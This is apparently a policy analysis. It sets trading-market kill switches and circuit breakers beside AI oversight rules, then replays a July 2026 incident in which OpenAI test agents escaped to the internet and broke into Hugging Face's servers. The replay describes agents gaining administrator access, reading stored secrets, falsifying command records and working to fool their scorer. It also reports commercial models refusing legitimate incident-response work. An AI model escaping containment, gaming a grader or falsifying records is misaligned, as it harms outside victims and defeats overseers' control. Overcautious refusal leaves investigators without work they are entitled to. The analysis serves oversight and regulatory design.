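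The halt requires no diagnosis because its trigger is a public number. The fall may come from a faulty program, a panic or genuinely bad news. In all three cases, a 15-minute pause does little enough harm to be justified under the earlier rule for stopping before the cause is known, and people can use the pause to find the cause. Trading then resumes automatically, so nobody has to prove first that the danger has passed.

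The 7% breaker halted the US market four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index did not fall as far as 13% on any of those days. That is consistent with the pause calming people, but the Federal Reserve was also intervening heavily, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without a halt.

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* (2016) reports that on 4 January, the first day, the market halted at 1.12 pm, reopened 15 minutes later and closed for the day at 1.33 pm, after six minutes of trading. It also reports that the market halted at about 9.42 am on 7 January. DW reported that prices reached the 7% limit one minute after trading resumed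 that day. The regulator suspended the breaker from the next day.

A likely explanation is that the breaker gave traders a reason to hurry. Traders who expect the market to close after a 7% fall will want to sell at 6%, and their sales push the price towards the limit. The two thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, so a market that reopened after the first halt had little room to recover. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought the triggers were too low and too close together.

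BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, noted that the breaker would have suspended trading 20 times in the previous summer alone, or about once every three trading days. Testing the rule on old prices could have shown beforehand that reaching the threshold was not a sign of an emergency in that market.

The regulator's spokesman said that the breaker had not been the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good. Two halts are too few to show how much of the fall it caused. Shanghai's main index rose by almost 2% on the first day without the breaker, which suggests that the breaker contributed to the fall, but one day is weak evidence.

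A rush to the limit is a danger only if traders know where the limit is. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges in the EU to publish their policies for handling volatility but lets them keep the exact parameters secret. But this secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether an exchange has applied its own threshold.

A market-wide breaker would also miss many faults at a single firm. Knight bought 80 stocks and sold 74 others in nearly equal amounts, so its effects on an index would largely have cancelled out.

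### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

In May 2022, more than four years after the five-second rule came into force, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) records what followed almost to the second.

| Time | Event |
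|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors internal trades, whose staff are on leave, hands its duties to another desk |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, of which 18 are visible without scrolling; the trader overrides all those that a trader can override |
| 08:56:40 to 08:56:46 | The trading system issues 284 alerts about unusually large orders |
| 09:07 | The trader sees that the desk's risk exposure is wrong |
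| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the remaining orders |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team reports the trade by e-mail to the desk that took over at 08:48 |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake and lost $48 million. A broad index of European shares fell by about 4% within five minutes.

The fault lasted 13 minutes and 50 seconds from the first order to the cancellation. Alerts appeared within seconds, but no one able to stop the trade took notice of them, so detection lasted until 09:07, about 75% of the total time. Diagnosis, decision and actuation together took three and a half minutes. As prices fell, staff on the covering desk, which normally looked after clients' trades, called other desks and read the news to find out why. If the sales ran at a steady rate, each minute added about $100 million, and a desk that had read the alerts and cancelled the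 orders within two minutes would have kept the total to about $200 million.

Both monitoring systems raised alarms but failed to get people's attention. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, the second team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The pop-up showed the trader too many warnings. It listed 711 genuine ones together, with a single button to dismiss nearly all of them, which gave the trader no reason to read any. Just before the orders left, another box displayed the true total, by then about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

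Automatic controls did far better than people, stopping about 93% of the basket. Limits that a trader can't override, known as *hard blocks*, stopped $248 billion before anything reached the market, and other controls suspended a further $163 billion during trading. A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped all of it, but the London desk didn't have one. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. London got one 11 days afterwards. Like Knight, Citigroup already had the control it needed in another part of the firm.

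One of the controls that did work suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far since the order arrived, but Citigroup had weakened it. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, the bank raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed the change until after the error. An expiry date on the change would have forced a review.

The two regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in total. The Prudential Regulation Authority had been giving the firm critical feedback on its controls since 2018, and the firm's own auditors had also found weaknesses. Citigroup was correcting many of them when the error happened, but years of supervision had not made it add the one block that would have stopped the error.

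### What supervisors expect of AI in trading

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* in February 2026 for the national authorities that supervise trading firms. The briefing points out that neither the EU's main law on financial markets nor Regulation 2017/589 mentions AI, and that the AI Act does not currently treat trading algorithms as high-risk systems. An AI program that trades shares must therefore have alerts within five seconds and a kill function under financial law, while one that rejects job applicants will only need a stop procedure with no time limit.

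ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and to account for signals from methods such as reinforcement learning and generative AI when they set their limits. It says firms should consider testing again after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The same danger exists for any AI system that its provider updates often.

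Two other points in the guidance would have helped in the cases above. A firm should apply its limits both to the original order and to the running total of the smaller orders made from it, which would have caught Knight's fault. A firm that buys algorithms from a supplier should also keep an unconditional ability to suspend them without the supplier's consent. The AI Act gives no such right to a hospital or bank whose system runs on a vendor's servers, but legislators could copy this provision into the Act almost word for word.

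### What carries over to AI

The duties about how a firm is organised are the easiest to apply to AI companies. Like a trading firm, an AI company can have a second monitor who doesn't report to the team running the system, test its emergency contacts at night, and name the person who may restart a system after an automatic halt. Trading firms also show that a legal deadline of a few seconds for alerts is workable, at least when a program can recognise the event.

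Unlike most uses of AI, trading has a central venue. Every order passes through an exchange that knows which firm sent it and can refuse it or halt the whole market. An AI agent may visit hundreds of websites, each of which sees at most a fragment of its activity. The nearest equivalent to an exchange is the point where the agent's actions leave the firm's own network. Many of the trading firms in the FCA's review place their limits at such a gateway, which blocks any order that breaches them. For payments, a bank could play part of the exchange's role.

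Limits also work only on things that can be counted. Shares and money are easy to count, and so are some actions of agents, such as payments, deleted records or messages sent. Suppose the wholesaler whose agent pays forged invoices at €1,000 an hour capped the agent's payments to new recipients at €3,000, after which a named employee would have to re-enable it. If the forgers were new recipients, the agent would stop after three hours instead of thirty, and the wholesaler would lose €3,000 instead of €30,000. The cap would sometimes delay payments to an honest new supplier.

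But no such limit would catch an agent that sends one confidential file to the wrong person, because the number of messages would look normal. Such a limit also wouldn't help with the lender's rejection rate, which staff can judge only over many cases. Copying the trading rules wholesale would protect well against agents that do too much of something, but poorly against those that do the wrong thing once.

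A kill function can withdraw orders that nobody has accepted, but it cannot reverse completed trades. It could not have undone Knight's 4 million trades, and Citigroup was left with the $1.4 billion in sales it had already made. Citigroup avoided a far larger loss partly because its program was spreading the sales over the whole day, so most of the orders were still waiting when the trader cancelled them. An agent with a large job could work the same way. If it spread the deletion of 10,000 customer records evenly over eight hours, a stop after 30 minutes would save all but 625 of them, though the firm would have to accept that the job takes a day.

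## The rules tested on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face. The test measured how well two of OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws, and the company had reduced their usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect their full ability. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face's servers, mainly to learn how to fool the program they thought would mark their work. No rule required an alert within five seconds, as one does for trading firms. Both companies have since published dated accounts, which make it possible to divide the response into stages and estimate how many hours each kind of rule could have saved.

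### The timeline

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed the agents' transcripts for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Their review focused on 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's response, so the later dates come mainly from OpenAI itself.

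| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security tool raises an alert; staff let the test continue |
| 5 July, 19:50 | OpenAI opens a security incident, then takes the compromised software store offline |
| 7 July, about 21:00 | Agents start running in the restarted test |
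| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first returns internal data to an agent |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Agents have administrator access to several groups of servers |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
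| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's security tool raises a new alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The accounts differ in a few places, including how long the agents' actions lasted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes 17,600 actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, spreads the same number over nearly four and a half days from 9 July. The shorter period fits the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face. According to *The agent was cheating on a test*, an analysis by the security vendor Anzenna, 4,914 of the actions took place elsewhere, before the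 agents reached Hugging Face.

OpenAI says the agents went from one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the first administrator access at 22:43, less than seven hours after the first command, so 13 hours is the upper limit for the whole expansion. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison relied on a conference talk to date OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July. OpenAI's later written report gives 17 July, which is the safer date.

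### Hours in each stage

For Hugging Face, the harmful fault began when its server first returned internal data and ended 57.6 hours later, with the last recorded action. According to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, Hugging Face's security software connected the signals and recognised an attack, but the alert did not get human operators' attention. The detection stage therefore continued after the alert.

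Hugging Face has not published when that alert fired, so the length of each stage can only be estimated. According to its disclosure, dated Thursday 16 July, the detection came "earlier this week" and the agents spread over a weekend. If a responder first took notice on Monday 13 July, detection lasted at least 43 hours, or three quarters of the total, leaving at most 14 hours for diagnosis, decision and actuation. Hugging Face shut the agents out without knowing which model they used or who was running them, so it didn't wait for a full diagnosis.

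OpenAI's detection took 276 hours, counting from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among its main findings that the company didn't know about the attack. OpenAI began stopping the test 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. It has not published when it made the decision, so the time spent on diagnosis and on the decision can't be separated.

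| Stage | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Probably at least 43 hours | 276 hours |
| Diagnosis and decision | Up to 14 hours, including actuation | 5.6 hours |
| Actuation | Included above | Up to 30 hours for the test; about 10 days for every copy of the model |
| Total | 58 hours | Up to 312 hours for the test; about three weeks for every copy |

Detection took at least 88% of OpenAI's total stopping time if only the system had to stop, and about 54% if the model and all its running copies had to stop. In the second case, actuation took 45%.

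Diagnosis and decision took at most 2% of the time, but they included some of the worst hours for OpenAI. Between the alert and the first stop, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of one machine and created an administrator account.

This speed could not have helped Hugging Face, because its 58 hours had ended almost six days before OpenAI's alert. To protect Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had to stop the test within about 76 hours of the agents' return to the internet.

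If the June and July events count as a single fault, detection ended with the June alert, and most of the next 22 days belong to the decision stage. OpenAI stopped and repaired its software store in between, which is a reason to treat July separately. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

### A stop that took ten days

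No single act stopped the model. OpenAI's report describes a series of them.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What could still run |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, from 17:37 | Began stopping active runs of the test | New runs of the test; other work with the same models |
| 20 July | Blocked the test from starting; removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created; disabled 311 folders used for their messages | Other work with the same family of models |
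| 23 July | Staff reported that all workloads of the model family had stopped; OpenAI locked down the weights | At least one saved version of the model |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the internal research model and its derivatives | The same saved version |
| 29 July | Found the saved version, which had little traffic, and shut it down | Nothing known |

The report of 23 July was wrong, because one version ran for six more days. OpenAI's table of key events lists no agent actions after 19 July, so the delay probably did little harm. The same mistake with a more dangerous model could have done much more harm.

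### Replaying the incident under each kind of rule

The table shows estimates of how much time a rule could have saved each company. The savings can't be added together because a monitor and a halt criterion would often save the same hours.

| Kind of rule | Did a binding duty cover this test? | Hugging Face's 58 hours | OpenAI's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | No | All | At least 223 of the 276 hours of detection |
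| Agent logs | No | Few or none | At most 5.6 hours; up to 147 if outsiders could identify the agents |
| Halt criterion | Only OpenAI's own framework, through California's SB 53 | All, if it had prevented the restart on 7 July | The whole incident, on the same condition; otherwise about 4.5 hours |
| Tested stop capability | No | None | Part of the 30 hours; most of the nine days after 20 July |
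| Reporting deadline | Probably not | None | None |

**Live monitoring.** OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on this test. The company estimates that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A page 24 hours before the break-in would have cut OpenAI's detection time by 223 hours. Under its present 30-minute rule, the company could then have stopped the test most of a day before the break-in.

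That estimate comes from the company whose monitors failed to cover the test, and it improved the monitors with the benefit of hindsight. A rough calculation supports it, though. Wijk and colleagues found that 53 agents had posted on the main message board within three hours of its first message, late on 8 July. If a live monitor had read a random 5% of the running agents' transcripts, the chance of missing all 53 would have been

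0.95⁵³ ≈ 7%

Even this thin coverage would have had a 93% chance of including at least one of them about two days before the break-in. The monitor would also have had to recognise what it read, and someone would have had to act, which did not happen on 27 June.

The AI Act's monitoring duty would not have applied, since the test involved no high-risk system and about 95% of the agents ran on an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

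**Agent logs.** Diagnosis was already quick in June, and in July OpenAI's responders started stopping runs within hours. Better logs could have removed only part of those 5.6 hours. The records were still poor in ways that would matter in another incident. Individual actions in the transcripts had no timestamps, so the outside reviewers had to reconstruct the times. Many agents also shared one password for the software store, which made them harder to tell apart.

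Logs of this size are also hard to interpret. In six days on site, the reviewers used roughly $400,000 of AI processing to work through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They warn that the AI tools made errors and that they probably missed some of them. Agents had also falsified command records in about 7% of the transcripts, in what looked like small experiments.

The commercial AI models that Hugging Face first used to analyse the attack logs refused much of the work, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. According to noze, an ordinary scan found only about a quarter of the secrets in the logs, and staff found the rest after decoding the agents' files. A company that cancelled only the secrets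 from the scan could have left the others usable. AI providers could prevent their models from refusing investigators by approving incident responders in advance, and a law could require them to offer this.

An identifier could have saved much more time than a log. If Hugging Face had known whose agents they were when it shut them out on 13 July, OpenAI could have stopped the test up to 147 hours earlier. But the agents reached Hugging Face through another organisation's computer, where an identifier attached at OpenAI's network boundary might have been lost. On 20 July Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. If Hugging Face already had that name when OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, a question about it could have started the search two days before OpenAI's own alert.

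**Halt criterion.** After agents gained administrator control of its software store, OpenAI fixed the known flaws and restarted the tests on 7 July. A halt criterion with a restart condition could have kept the tests off until someone explained why the agents were attacking the store.

This could have prevented the whole July incident, but it is the most optimistic estimate, because a manager with a model to evaluate might have accepted a thin explanation. A criterion that worked only on 19 July would have saved less time but still reduced the harm. If responders had stopped the test an hour after the alert, at 13:03, agents would not yet have read the 956 secrets or taken over the machine.

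OpenAI's framework would not have stopped the test, because the break-in crossed none of its thresholds. SANS, a security training organisation, published a summary of a post-mortem that calls for each agent to have a named human owner and for authority to shut it down to be agreed in advance. That rule would have applied in both June and July, because it would depend on the agents' behaviour rather than their capability.

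**Tested stop capability.** A faster switch would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't know it needed one, but it could have shortened the ten days between the first stop on 19 July and the last on 29 July. A drill that compared the list of running copies with the computers in use would have had a good chance of finding the forgotten version. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt tests across the company by type of agent, task or workload.

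Many of the agents stopped at once at about 01:30 on 12 July, which may also have shown, by accident, that a mass stop was possible. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. Recorded actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 the next day. Even this large partial stop did not end the harm, because the remaining agents continued the attack for another 37 hours.

H.R. 9917, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would probably require a means of stopping such a prototype, even though OpenAI doesn't sell it. The bill covers a firm because of the technology it sells, but the duty then applies to any of that firm's "covered technology", which is defined only by the cost of the computing used to develop the system. OpenAI could reply that the rest of the bill is about products, so the drafters should mention internal models expressly.

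**Reporting deadline.** OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public the next day, faster than any AI incident deadline would have required. A deadline that started with the alert on 19 July would have changed nothing.

If near misses had to be reported, the deadline could have run from 5 July, when OpenAI found the compromised store. A 72-hour limit would have required a report by the evening of 8 July, about 57 hours before the break-in. A seven-day limit, the longest that H.R. 9477 allows, would have let OpenAI wait until 12 July, a day after the break-in. Even the earlier report would have helped only if an official had read it and persuaded OpenAI to stop the test within those 57 hours, which is a lot to expect given how slowly officials responded to the Medicare breach.

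### Whether an escaped agent is still in a test

Under H.R. 9917, an event is a covered incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or having it attack something, to find its weaknesses. The bill requires red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment. Once the agents were on the open internet, OpenAI no longer controlled their environment, so it would be hard for the company to rely on the red-teaming part of the exclusion.

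The words "other structured testing" are a bigger problem, because the bill doesn't define them. OpenAI could argue that agents with a set task, a limited budget and an automatic scorer were still in a structured test wherever they went. The stronger argument is that events on Hugging Face's servers fell outside the test, even if their cause lay inside it, because the servers were never part of the test and the company had not agreed to take part.

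The break-in would also have to match one of the bill's types of incident. It killed nobody and probably did far too little damage to qualify on those grounds, so it would have to count as pursuit of an unintended goal or as concealment from a monitor. Pursuit of an unintended goal seems to fit, because OpenAI wanted the agents to solve their tasks and they put much of their joint effort into deceiving the scorer. Concealment is less certain, because the agents falsified records to mislead a test scorer, which may not count as a monitor.

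The published draft of the bill is dated 13 July, the day Hugging Face shut out the agents and three days before the public heard of the break-in, so the exclusion could not have been written with this case in mind. It would be easy to fix. Congress could limit the exclusion to behaviour that the test was designed to provoke, as H.R. 9477 does, and end it when an agent enters a system whose owner has not consented. Ordinary red-teaming would remain exempt, so developers would still have good reason to test their models.

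The EU's exclusion is broader. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers tests like OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of an AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service. That description fits the internal prototype well, but it does not fit GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that ran about 5% of the agents, if OpenAI had already put that model on the EU market by the time of the test.

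The exemption also applies only to research, testing and development activity, and taking data from another company's servers is none of these in any ordinary sense. A court could therefore treat the test as exempt and the break-in as subject to the Act. Article 2(8) withholds the exemption from testing in real-world conditions, but this gives only limited support for applying the Act here. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside one.

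The literal wording of the exemption favours OpenAI for the prototype, but its purpose favours the Commission, since laboratory work deserves lighter rules partly because outsiders are not exposed to it. Even if the Commission won, the Act would set no maximum time for detecting or stopping an escaped agent. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. The Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August, after OpenAI had shut down the last copy.

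### What the authorities did afterwards

Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement by 16 July, and The Decoder says the company contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. On 3 August Schneier, a security specialist, asked why OpenAI was not facing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. Schneier compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread across the early internet and led to its author's conviction. Prosecuting OpenAI would be harder, because the Act's main offences require knowing or intentional conduct. The worm's author released it on purpose, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet.

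The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry during the summer into possible unfair or deceptive practices by OpenAI and Anthropic. It confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The consumer protection law behind the inquiry is better suited to a firm that has misled its customers than to one that has lost control of a test, but the agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards.

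By the same month, about twelve weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, 136 days after the disclosure, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. Both companies had by then described agents that left their test environments and broke into other systems, so the investigations would go beyond Hugging Face.

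None of these steps could have shortened the July incident, because the last copy of the model was off before the public heard of any of them. An investigation could still affect the next incident by settling whether the research exemption protects a firm whose agents escape. Until then, an authority that learns of an ongoing escape will have to spend part of its decision stage working out whether it may act.
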